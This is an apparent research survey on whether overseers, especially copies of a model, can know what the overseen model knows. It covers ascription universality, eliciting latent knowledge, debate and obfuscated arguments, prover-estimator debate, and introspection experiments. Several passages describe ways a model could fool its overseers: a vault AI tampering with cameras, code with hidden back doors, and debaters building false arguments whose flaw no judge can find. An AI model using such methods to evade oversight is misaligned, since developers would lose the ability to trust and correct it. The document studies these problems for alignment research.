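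Dai also observed that people run the same risk when they make their own decisions. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try several defences, find that the alarms stop after one of them, and keep using that defence even though it only fooled the detector. Training a separate agent is therefore not the only source of the danger, but it increases the danger because it tries far more defences than a person would and keeps whichever ones stop the alarms.

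Christiano's reply to Dai assumes that the developer wants to stay *competitive*, that is, to build a model about as capable as one built without regard to safety. A developer who could accept a weaker model might adopt Dai's rule, though it is vague, and do without informed oversight for many tasks. A developer who needs to stay competitive can still tolerate some extra computing. An overseer that uses ten times as much computing as M adds only about 10% to the total if it scores one in a hundred of M's actions. Excluding every action that works for obscure reasons may hurt competitiveness much more, especially if, as Christiano suspects, much intelligent human behaviour also works for obscure reasons.

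### What it means to know everything a model knows

So far, "M knows that the rewrite probably has a flaw" has been an informal phrase. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tried to define precisely what knowledge an overseer must share with M. He calls the property *ascription universality*, a deliberately awkward term because he expected better definitions to replace it. Roughly, a question-answering system is universal if it is better informed than any computation somewhat simpler than itself. The definition first establishes what the system and the computation each believe, then compares their beliefs.

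To find out what the overseer believes, one asks it. This works only if the overseer answers honestly and in a language that it shares with the questioner. Asking will not do for M, since the worry is about information that M's answers leave out. Let C be any computation, such as M itself or the process that trained M. Christiano lists several ways of ascribing beliefs to C:

- One can put questions to C in a suitable form and take its answers as its beliefs, or ask what beliefs would explain those answers.
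- One can suppose that C is trying to achieve something and infer what it would have to believe for its choices to make sense. A chess program's moves might imply that a pawn is worth three tempi, a tempo being one turn's advantage.
- One can ask how C's output depends on the facts. If a program returns 1 for the number 113,327 and would have returned 0 had the number not been prime, then in this sense the program knows that it is prime.

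We can also apply these methods to a part of C, or to C under certain conditions. For example, a system that answers the same question differently in Spanish and English could have two sets of beliefs.

Christiano requires the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that any *reasonable* method ascribes to C. A method is reasonable if C does the difficult computation rather than the method itself. For example, a program that always prints "yes" will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. A method that credits the program with knowing the theorem is unreasonable, because the method, not the program, has supplied the mathematics. Christiano has no formal test for when this happens, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

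### Epistemic dominance

Even true information makes some estimates worse, so no overseer could be closer to the truth than C on every quantity, and being better informed than C can't require that. For example, before anyone looks at a rolled die, the expected number is 3.5. If the die shows 2 and someone reveals only that the number is even, the expected number rises to 4, which is further from the truth.

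Christiano therefore introduces a third party and asks whose beliefs the third party would go by. Write E₁[X] for the overseer's estimate of a quantity X, E₂[X] for the estimate ascribed to C, and E[X] for the third party's own. From the third party's point of view, the overseer's beliefs *dominate* those of C if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. Φ stands for something the third party might learn about what the overseer and C believe. The left side is the third party's estimate of X after learning it. The right side is the third party's best guess, after learning the same thing, at the overseer's estimate of X. The condition requires the two to be equal, so that whatever the third party hears about either set of beliefs, it goes by the overseer's.

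In the login example, let X be 1 if the rewrite has a flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The third party learns that the overseer puts the chance of a flaw at about 1% and M puts it at about 90%. The right side of the equation is then about 0.01, and the left side would match it if the third party trusted the overseer completely. But most people would abandon the 1% figure on hearing that the model that wrote the code was 90% sure of a flaw. If their estimate rose to 60%, the left side would be 0.60 and the overseer would fail the test. An overseer that knew what M knew would have either reached a figure near 90% or had a reason for disagreeing that the third party could trust.

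Christiano calls a property nice if, roughly, it is simple to define and a person could confirm it by checking finitely many estimates to limited precision. This restriction is meant to avoid paradox. For example, suppose X is 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knew the overseer's exact estimate could then show that it was wrong, whatever it was. Christiano is not certain that his condition is exactly right for quantities that depend on the beliefs themselves.

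Dominance is the condition that the informed oversight argument requires. Let U(a) be how good action a really is, and let the reward be the overseer's estimate, r(a) = E₁[U(a)]. If M chooses a₁ over a₂ because a₁ has the higher reward, then the overseer expects a₁ to be better. A third party from whose point of view the overseer dominates M must also expect a₁ to be better, even after learning everything that M believes about the two actions. So M's private information no longer gives the third party any reason to think that M chose badly. As before, this assumes that M chooses the action with the higher reward, so it doesn't cover cases where training has failed to produce that behaviour.

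Garber, Subramani and colleagues prove a similar result in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* about when to leave a decision to one party. A human and an AI system with the same goal must decide whether to switch the system off, and each may have information that the other lacks. If one of them knows everything the other knows, they lose nothing by letting that one decide alone. Unlike this result, dominance does not assume that M shares the overseer's goal, which is why Christiano hopes to use it for models whose goals are in doubt.

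The comparison between the overseer and M depends on how each arrived at its beliefs as well as on what it believes. Suppose one program estimates a quantity by careful calculation and another has the same number hard-coded as a guess. A third party might trust only the first, although the outputs are identical. By this standard, an overseer that agrees with M by luck does not dominate M.

### A family of overseers

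No single overseer can dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated than the overseer. Christiano defines universality for a family of overseers, A[C], in which each overseer depends on the computation C that it must dominate. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, just as a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any other machine's program) is only modestly slower than the machine it simulates. An overseer that needed a million times C's resources would be of little practical use.

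In the *idealised* version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and the overseer can search perfectly for the best argument or answer. One candidate is a debate between perfect debaters that lasts somewhat longer when C is more complex. Another is a form of HCH that searches perfectly for the best answers. Christiano said he hoped to show that such a system with a budget of kn, for some fixed k above 1, dominates one with a budget of n.

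In the *practical* version, perfect search is infeasible, so the overseer uses C itself as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, A[C] might be a debate whose debaters share weights and activations with the network throughout training. C has already done much of the search for what is true, so the sharing is meant to make up for the search that the debaters cannot do. It is a separate question whether shared weights give the debaters the network's knowledge.

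Universality doesn't require the overseer to understand completely how C works. A linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably contains no facts that a person with the same data couldn't obtain, so an overseer can dominate it without tracing every step of its arithmetic. But the overseer must not ignore a method just because it is opaque. Christiano's example is a computation that searches for a simple program that labels images correctly, then runs that program on new images. Since the program has worked before, its labels deserve some trust. If it labels a picture "dog" because the picture contains a certain curve that dogs usually have, the overseer must know about the curve and that it is evidence of a dog.

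Dominance is relative to a third party's beliefs, so it cannot guarantee that C never outwits the overseer. C might act on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. Dominance means that the third party has no reason to expect this. For example, if C proposes a computer design with a back door that is likely to work, then A[C] knows about the back door too. Christiano thinks this should be enough, because the case for worrying about advanced AI rests on reasons to expect something bad, and universality would remove this reason. He adds that if a developer selects from a very large number of computations, one of them may well trick the overseer. In that case A must dominate the whole process, including the selection.

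### Four kinds of reasoning that an overseer must match

Christiano tested the idea on several kinds of computation, and warned that this part of his work was extremely informal. In the first three, C has a set of past questions with known answers. C searches for a program f that predicts those answers, then uses f on new questions. The overseer is HCH, which can see the same past questions.

**Deduction.** Suppose f starts from axioms, such as the rules of poker and the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying, and draws conclusions in short steps. HCH can follow the steps and check how well the axioms predict what happened. If the axioms implied a 90% probability for each of 20 outcomes that then occurred, and coin-flipping implied 50%, the evidence would favour the axioms by (0.9 / 0.5)²⁰, or about 127,000 to 1. An overseer that had thought the axioms 10,000 times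 less likely than coin-flipping would now consider them nearly 13 times more likely. Once HCH trusts the axioms, it can repeat the deductions and reach every conclusion f reached.

**Modelling.** Here f answers questions by simulating a physical situation. HCH can learn to trust the simulation in the same way, but it must then work out what the simulation implies. If f simulates a room atom by atom, and Alice and Bob are in the room, C arguably has detailed beliefs about them, but only in the form of positions of atoms. To obtain these beliefs, HCH must find a *bridging hypothesis*, a rule that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people. It could search through possible rules and prefer those that explain things it already knows about the room. Christiano hopes this search is not much harder than the one that found the simulation, but he has no proof.

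**Alien reasoning.** The hardest of these programs predicts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a square table A. Each row stands for some statement about the world, and so does the matching column, but only the first statement, that the market will rise, has a label. The entry A(i, j) is supposed to be the probability that statements i and j are both true, so A(j, j) is the probability that statement j is true. This imposes certain rules:

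- If statement i is certainly true, then A(i, j) = A(j, j), because "both are true" then amounts to "j is true".
- If statements i and j together imply statement k, then A(i, j) ≤ A(i, k).
- The table must be *positive semidefinite*, a condition that every table of genuine probabilities of this kind meets because the average of a squared number is never negative.

Among the tables that obey the rules, f picks the one with the largest determinant (a single number calculated from all the entries) and outputs that table's first entry as its forecast. If the forecasts are good, the other entries probably contain information too, perhaps about interest rates or company profits. The overseer must work out what the rows stand for and whether to believe the numbers. It may have no argument for why f works, since such an argument could be harder to find than f itself, and there may be no clear argument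 for some good methods.

Christiano suggests that the overseer compare two explanations for f's success. In the first, a certain way of matching rows to statements makes the rules hold, and the method makes good forecasts for some separate reason. In the second, the world tends to have a large determinant when one matches rows to statements in that way, which explains both facts. Christiano hopes the second is simpler, in which case a careful Bayesian reasoner would favour it and come to trust the rest of the table. He calls this discussion speculative, partly because no existing theory of Bayesian reasoning really covers the situation.

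**A reasoner that designs another.** In the last case, C contains a process f that designs a new reasoning process g, as a programmer might write code and trust it after only light testing. g has little track record for the overseer to rely on. But if the overseer already dominates f, it has whatever reasons f had for thinking that g would work. Starting with that extra knowledge, it can try to dominate g too. Christiano is tentatively optimistic about this case, and much more worried about opaque methods that "just work".

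Deduction is the easiest case for an overseer, because the statements are already in a form it can use and it only needs to check them. With modelling and alien reasoning, oversight depends on finding the correct interpretation with reasonable effort, which Christiano hopes is possible but doesn't argue for. Trained neural networks seem closer to modelling and alien reasoning than to deduction, since nobody has labelled most of what their activations represent.

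### Objections to the definition

Under this definition, dominance depends on who the third party is. If the third party knows any fact that the overseer doesn't, the overseer fails to meet the definition. One commenter gave the example of a random number that the third party has just thought of. No overseer could know it, so the third party would not adopt the overseer's estimate, even though knowing the number has nothing to do with oversight.

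The commenter proposed a weaker condition: once the third party has heard the overseer's estimate of X, learning more about what the overseer and C believe should not change the third party's own estimate. Christiano answered with a counterexample. Suppose the overseer and C both know two sealed results, the first 20 and the second 80, but only the third party knows that X is the second. The overseer's estimate of X is 50, halfway between them. If the third party hears only this estimate, it will expect X to be about 50, but if it also hears that the overseer believes the second result is 80, it will expect 80. The overseer therefore fails the weaker condition too, even though C knows nothing that the overseer doesn't.

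Christiano accepts that a judgement of universality holds only for those who share the relevant knowledge. A debate might be universal from his point of view if he is the judge, but not if Alice is, unless he believes that she knows everything he knows. Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well, but a user with different beliefs might disagree. He thinks such disagreement is no worse a problem for AI than for any other product.

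The dependence is more troublesome for HCH. Very complex inputs might lead the people in HCH to behave badly, so Christiano would restrict them to simpler ones. This also deprives them of knowledge that people can use only when they see a large amount at once. One would then have to assess the overseer from the viewpoint of someone with similarly reduced knowledge, and another commenter asked why anyone with more knowledge should accept the result. Christiano replied that people should be fairly reassured to learn that they would expect good outcomes from an AI if they knew little chemistry. The AI might still cause a chemical accident that they could have foreseen, he said, but overall they should not expect a safety problem. The reply is convincing where the missing knowledge has little to do with the AI's work, but less so if the AI runs a chemical plant. Christiano regards the difficulty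 as a defect of the definition and would prefer one based on *justified* belief, though he notes that philosophers have worked on similar problems without making the kind of progress he needs.

Another objection is that behaviour does not determine beliefs. A commenter had argued that no one can in general deduce an agent's preferences from its outputs, and said the same of beliefs. An agent that makes a bad chess move may have a false belief about the position or may not be trying to win, and no one can tell which from the move alone. On this view, anyone who ascribes beliefs to C is deciding what C believes rather than discovering it. Christiano's definition avoids this decision, as he explained when someone else asked whether a program that adds numbers has beliefs about addition. He does not assume that there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes, and he requires the overseer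 to do at least as well as every reasonable ascription. One may even say that the program has beliefs about which operations please God. A third party would have no reason to trust such arbitrary beliefs, so they don't make the overseer's task harder, and only beliefs that C's own work has made accurate are hard to dominate.

This answers the objection that the definition needs one correct reading of C, but the definition still depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which is undefined. If the test for a reasonable reading is too strict, it may exclude the reading on which M knows about a flaw, and the overseer would then meet the definition without knowing about the flaw.

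*Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a different gap. If an AI system that deceives its developers were replaced with an enormous table listing what it would have done in every situation, the table would take the same harmful actions without doing any reasoning. A method that looks only at the table's internal workings would find no hidden beliefs, so an overseer could dominate the table and wrongly declare it safe. No one will build such a table, but training could produce a network that partly works like one, particularly if a powerful amplified system does the distilling.

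Christiano agreed that the table is easy to dominate and said that the overseer should try to dominate the process that produced it. In the login example, the reasons M writes a certain flawed check may have influenced its training without remaining as knowledge in M. An overseer that knew everything in M's weights could then still lack information it needed. Hubinger points out that this makes any guarantee harder to obtain. Even if researchers could make everything inside a network transparent, they might also have to make its training transparent.

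### From idealised to practical overseers

Christiano names three practical candidates for a universal overseer. The first is a debate before a human judge, in which the debaters train jointly with M and can refer to individual examples in the training data. The second is a version of HCH that searches for good answers using a model trained jointly with M, and its overseer can also consult individual training examples. The third is HCH with interpretability tools that show what M is computing and relate its behaviour to its training data. All three give the overseer more than a copy of M's weights, since they add the training data, M's activations or joint training with M.

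Christiano asked separately whether each procedure would be universal if its searches were perfect, and whether shared weights or interpretability tools were strong enough to replace perfect search. For a practical scheme, both must be true. According to *Towards formalizing universality*, none of the candidates is plausibly universal "without some additional mechanisms", even if debate or HCH is universal in its idealised form. Christiano did not say what those mechanisms would be. He preferred to find out what universality requires by studying the idealised versions before dealing with the algorithms.

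## Whether the same weights give the overseer the same knowledge

Christiano's practical overseers all have something besides M's weights, whereas the second session that the engineer opens has only the weights and whatever text she gives it. To trust that session to know what M knows, she has to accept five premises:

1. M's weights, context and activations contain whatever M knows about its action.
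2. A copy of M contains the same information.
3. The copy can use that information when someone asks it about the action.
4. The copy answers in terms that a human can use.
5. The copy answers truthfully.

If all five are true, she can get all of the first session's knowledge of the login change from the second session, without M's training data or tools for reading its activations.

Premise 1 is more secure than the others. It is close to true by definition, because a network can store its knowledge only in its weights, apart from notes it has saved to a file. Hubinger's example of the enormous table showed that the reasons that shaped M in training may leave no trace in it, but in that case they aren't part of M's knowledge either.

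### What only the acting instance knows

Premise 2 holds if the copy reads M's whole transcript, because it then computes practically the same activations as M did. In the transformer networks behind most current language models, a question added at the end does not change the activations for the text before it. Without the transcript, the copy has to use the forty finished files to infer what M was doing.

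A reviewer exactly as capable as the author can still find it hard to detect what the author has done. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a person who tampers with a security camera while someone of similar ability tries to work out what happened. The camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The attacker thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has exploited them, and concludes that the camera is fine. If both picked three at random, the observer would have a 3% chance of checking the one the attacker used.

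Two copies of a model would probably do better than two people, since the same weights tend to produce the same ideas. But if M was looking for a way to fool the camera and the copy is looking for signs of trouble, the two tasks may bring different vulnerabilities to mind. More computing time would help, because an overseer that works through all hundred vulnerabilities will eventually reach number 9.

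### Knowing how to act and knowing how to answer

Even with the whole transcript, a copy may be unable to turn what it knows into an answer. In an interview with Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the example of an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails and could be much better than he is at judging which email will get a response. The AI uses that skill to choose its wording, but training that rewards only getting responses gives it no practice at explaining why the wording works. Christiano also said he expects a trained network to be fragmented, with many parts that one could describe as beliefs about something, rather than to have one coherent set of beliefs. If so, the part of M that chooses the words may have little connection to the part that answers questions about them.

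Human experts have a similar difficulty. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. They concluded that an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's only reason may be a feeling, gained from working on many similar problems, that one way of setting up the calculation will get messy.

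A developer could train the copy to explain itself, but this may be expensive. Christiano, Cotra and Xu compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. They think the explaining model could well cost significantly more to train. How well current models can report what they know is an empirical question, but a model that reports fluently may still report the wrong thing.

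### The vault and the camera

Researchers investigating what a model has learned most often ask it in some way, according to EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The term "eliciting latent knowledge" comes from Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which uses it for the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when no one can check the answer. ARC's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

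The central example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery in three steps:

1. A *predictor* receives the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted judgement and carries it out.

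Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the predicted video still looks perfect. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to compute what will happen to the diamond and the camera, so its activations must somehow reflect the tampering. The developer could install more cameras, but a strong enough search might find a plan that makes the video from every camera look perfect.

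ARC's starting proposal is to add a *reporter*, a second output stage that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter shares the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, so it has access to the predictor's activations as well as its weights. This is more access than a copy has if it sees only the finished work. The remaining problem is getting the reporter to translate the activations correctly.

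To train the reporter, people need questions they can answer confidently. They can let a weak AI operate the vault, so they understand everything that happens, and label those cases. Two very different reporters would fit the labels perfectly.

The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. Suppose the predictor represents what is at every position in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports which of these descriptions fits.

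The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A robber visibly takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A plan that no one can follow replaces it with a fake | In the room | Gone | In the room |

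Only cases like the first two appear in the training data, so the labels don't favour either reporter. If people make mistakes, the labels favour the human simulator. For example, if people mislabelled 10 of 1,000 cases, a perfect direct translator would match 990 labels and a perfect human simulator would match all 1,000.

The same ambiguity arises if a developer trains a copy of M to say whether a code change has a security flaw, using small changes that engineers have checked. The copy might learn to report what it knows or to predict what engineers would conclude. In the second case, it would give the same verdict on the forty-file change that the engineer would have reached herself. The copy needs no hidden aim to do this, unlike one that withholds information on purpose.

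Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already modelled the scene. They do not claim that training will produce a human simulator, but they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one consistent situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples are good evidence that human labels do not determine which reporter training produces, but they do not show how often it would produce the wrong one.

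### Better labels and better helpers

An obvious improvement is to label cases that would fool an ordinary observer. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera and then label the result truthfully. A reporter that imitates the ordinary observer would get these cases wrong, but one that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks all hundred vulnerabilities, would get them right. This second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands, such as one that uses an obscure property of transistors to corrupt the computer's memory.

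The developer could then use debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling to help people understand such attacks. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods produce honest assistants. They object that acquiring some kinds of knowledge may take less computing by training a network than by anything resembling human science. Assistants able to teach people everything the predictor has learned might then need far more computing than the predictor itself. If the assistants used only about as much computing as the predictor, people would still not understand some attacks, and a reporter that simulated these better-informed people would miss those attacks too. The objection is weaker for a developer who can supply the extra computing.

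A more speculative method, *imitative generalisation*, searches directly for the change in people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. But the best picture for prediction might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and people could then use it to label only the video. Christiano and colleagues think people might still recognise the right correspondence if they could inspect the new picture, much as we might locate ourselves in the code of a simulation of our universe, but they had no general procedure for recognising it.

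Since more data may not be enough, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for a *regulariser*, an extra training term that favours one reporter over another when both fit the labels. ARC's *ELK prize results* describe one that rewards a reporter for answers that are harder to predict, or that change more when the predictor's state changes. The idea is that a human simulator ignores most of that state, so its answers vary too little.

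The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the video would be 90% sure that the diamond is in the room, this reporter answers yes for 90% of states and no for the rest. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but don't reflect the predictor's knowledge of the diamond. Sensitivity to M's activations is therefore weak evidence that an overseer understands them.

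### Obfuscated arguments

In debate, the developer gets truthful answers by rewarding an opponent for exposing false claims, rather than by training a copy on labels and hoping that it stays honest. If the opponent has the same knowledge as the model making a claim, it should be able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano found that this can fail because a debater can build a false argument whose flaw neither side can find. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

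Suppose M defends the login change with 100 steps, each about one part of the code, and the change is safe only if every step is right. M's copy is confident that the change is unsafe because it resembles many bad ones from training, but it doesn't know where the flaw is. About any single step, it can honestly say only that the step is 99% likely to be sound. If the steps are independent, the probability that the whole argument is sound is

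0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The argument is therefore more likely than not to contain a flaw, but a judge who examines any one step will almost certainly find nothing wrong. If exactly one step is flawed, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

The judge can't reject all long arguments, because an honest one may look the same as a dishonest one. If M is right and all 100 steps are sound, a dishonest copy can still claim that each has a 1% chance of being wrong. To be 90% confident of the whole argument, the judge would have to be about 99.9% confident of each step. The honest arguments in the physics debates had this problem too. Some had around 30 parts with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a part to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

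Such an argument is simple to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can then split each assertion in the same way with a new statement. Seven rounds of splitting give 128 assertions, of which exactly one is false, and someone who doesn't know whether the chosen statements are true can't tell which.

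Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a very large number, is composite (the product of smaller numbers), but no one knows its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that one of the claims is false, because the number is composite. To say which, the honest debater would have to learn something about the factors, which is believed to be practically impossible.

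They didn't expect this trick to succeed, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than proving the test correct. They were more concerned about physics, where, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. A commenter suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the argument was suspicious. The reply was that the debater's suspicion might itself rest on a feel for physics that it couldn't justify to the judge.

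If the engineer could rely on the copy to be truthful, she could ask it whether the change was safe and accept the answer. Debate is supposed to make the truthful answer win without relying on either debater's honesty, but having the same knowledge does not guarantee that.

Irving and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming perfect play in their proof that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the debaters' own resources. If an argument is short enough for a debater to write out in full, the opponent can search it for a contradiction or an unsupported step. But then the judge loses the main benefit of debate, settling a huge argument by looking at a small part of it.

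Amplification has an equivalent problem. A person may split a question into parts that M doesn't know how to answer, and the final answer can then be wrong. Telling this apart from a good split with a right answer sometimes requires working through the whole tree of questions.

### Cross-examining a saved copy

Barnes and Christiano deal with ambiguity through cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. Without this rule, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning suited it.

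If M says that "the login path" checks every token, its opponent can ask the saved copy whether that path includes password resets. The copy doesn't know which answer would help M later. M must therefore either decide from the start what it means, which lets the opponent attack that meaning, or risk being contradicted by its copy. No one can save a copy of a person, so the human experiments could only approximate this, for example by bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate up to the original statement.

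In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. But this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and cross-examination doesn't solve obfuscated arguments. A debater can make an obfuscated argument without contradicting itself, because a saved copy will honestly answer that each step is probably right.

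### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. Instead of finding the flaw, it only has to give reasonable probabilities:

1. The *prover* answers a yes-or-no question, and the *estimator* gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false among them, which also fixes a probability for each claim alone.
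3. The prover chooses one smaller claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with the chosen claim, until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

In each round, the prover is rewarded for correctly predicting whether the estimator's probability for a claim is higher or lower than its probabilities for the smaller claims imply. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces the probabilities for the smaller claims. The reward grows with the size of the error, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

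If an argument has 100 steps and one unknown flaw, the estimator can assign each step a 1% chance of being false, with exactly one false step overall. These probabilities imply that the whole argument fails. To gain, the prover must find a step for which 1% is clearly wrong, but it can't locate the flaw either. A step picked at random is probably true, so the estimator is off by only one percentage point.

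The estimator can use the same probabilities against a sound argument. An honest prover knows that all 100 steps are true, but at any one step it can show only that the estimator was off by one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if a chance of error of at most ε about each smaller claim guarantees a chance of error of at most ρ × ε about the main claim. For 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step can add up to a 100% chance of error about the main claim.

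Other arguments tolerate errors much better. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the main claim is that most studies support it. That claim fails only if at least 10 of the 40, or a quarter, are wrong. A 25% chance of error on each can therefore make the main claim certain to fail, so ρ is 4. For code, the prover might supply many overlapping tests so that the case for the change doesn't depend on any single one.

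Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels of splitting:

- If the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing.

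With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/256, while one that is right half the time can expect at most 1/512 plus the margin. Honesty therefore earns more, but by so little that the margin must be very small for training to detect the difference. The limit on a dishonest prover's reward holds even when its arguments are unstable, so the method doesn't reward false claims on average, though it may reject true claims that have only unstable arguments. It can still give the wrong verdict on a particular question. The proof also assumes that the human judges the final small claims correctly.

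The original theorem had a mistake in its definition of stability, which used probabilities conditional on other claims. A version dated July 2026 corrects the definition by instead limiting the error in each smaller claim's overall probability.

The estimator in the proof counts as an extension of M here because it consists of many calls to the prover plus some extra computation. The computation it needs scales with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to break up a long argument a few claims at a time.

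The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which no one has for the questions that debate is meant to settle. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable estimator of modest size exists, but gives no procedure that a developer could run to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest training the two sides so that the estimator learns its best response to whatever strategy the prover adopts. They leave the question of how well this works to experiments with language models.

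## Experiments on models' access to their own knowledge

Researchers have tested whether a model can use what it knows about itself and put it into words. When choosing an overseer, it is useful to compare a copy of the overseen model with an outsider, a model of similar ability that has different weights and sees the same text. If the outsider learns as much about the overseen model as the copy does, the engineer gains no extra knowledge by asking the copy.

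### Producing, recognising and stating

The earliest of these experiments involved only one model. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI model to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques that named a flaw. Because the same weights did all three jobs, the researchers expected any knowledge of a mistake that was available for answering to be available for critiquing too. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

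They measured the three skills on one scale by using each to obtain an answer, which people then rated:

- **Producing:** take one answer from the model.
- **Recognising:** take two answers and keep the one that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Stating:** take two answers, have the model criticise both, and keep the one whose critique reveals the less serious flaw in a person's judgement.

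If the model could state every flaw it recognised, the last two methods should work equally well. In summarisation, recognising flaws gave better answers than stating them, by about the same margin for small and large models. It also did better on logic puzzles, but stating flaws did better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

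The gap is an imperfect measure of hidden knowledge. It can be too large, because a model might rate an answer lower for sounding like a careless writer without knowing of any flaw. It can also be too small, because a person checks the critiques, so the model can guess at flaws with little penalty for being wrong. These models also learned to criticise by imitating people, so they are unlikely to point out flaws that no person would have.

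Even so, people who saw the critiques found 45% of the flaws that other people had planted in misleading summaries, compared with 27% for people working alone. An overseer that only gives a score may draw on more of M's knowledge than one that has to name the flaw, but a person can check the overseer's judgment only if it names the flaw.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) added a comparison with an outside model. They asked models to predict, without writing out any reasoning, some property of an answer they would give in another session. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say "u" when asked for the second character of its response. They also asked models whether their answer would be an even number, and whether they would choose the option that brings more wealth.

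The researchers trained Meta's Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour, then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. A difference in general ability can't explain both results. A lack of training data doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy at predicting Llama either, because that accuracy stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000 examples.

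In a further test, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. An up-to-date copy may therefore predict M better than an earlier checkpoint, at least after training that changes how M behaves.

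Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, working out the answer they would give and then the property they were asked about, before writing anything. This would explain why the advantage disappears for long answers. The models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, any better than by always guessing the most common result. A change to forty files is also a long output, so the advantage may not apply there either.

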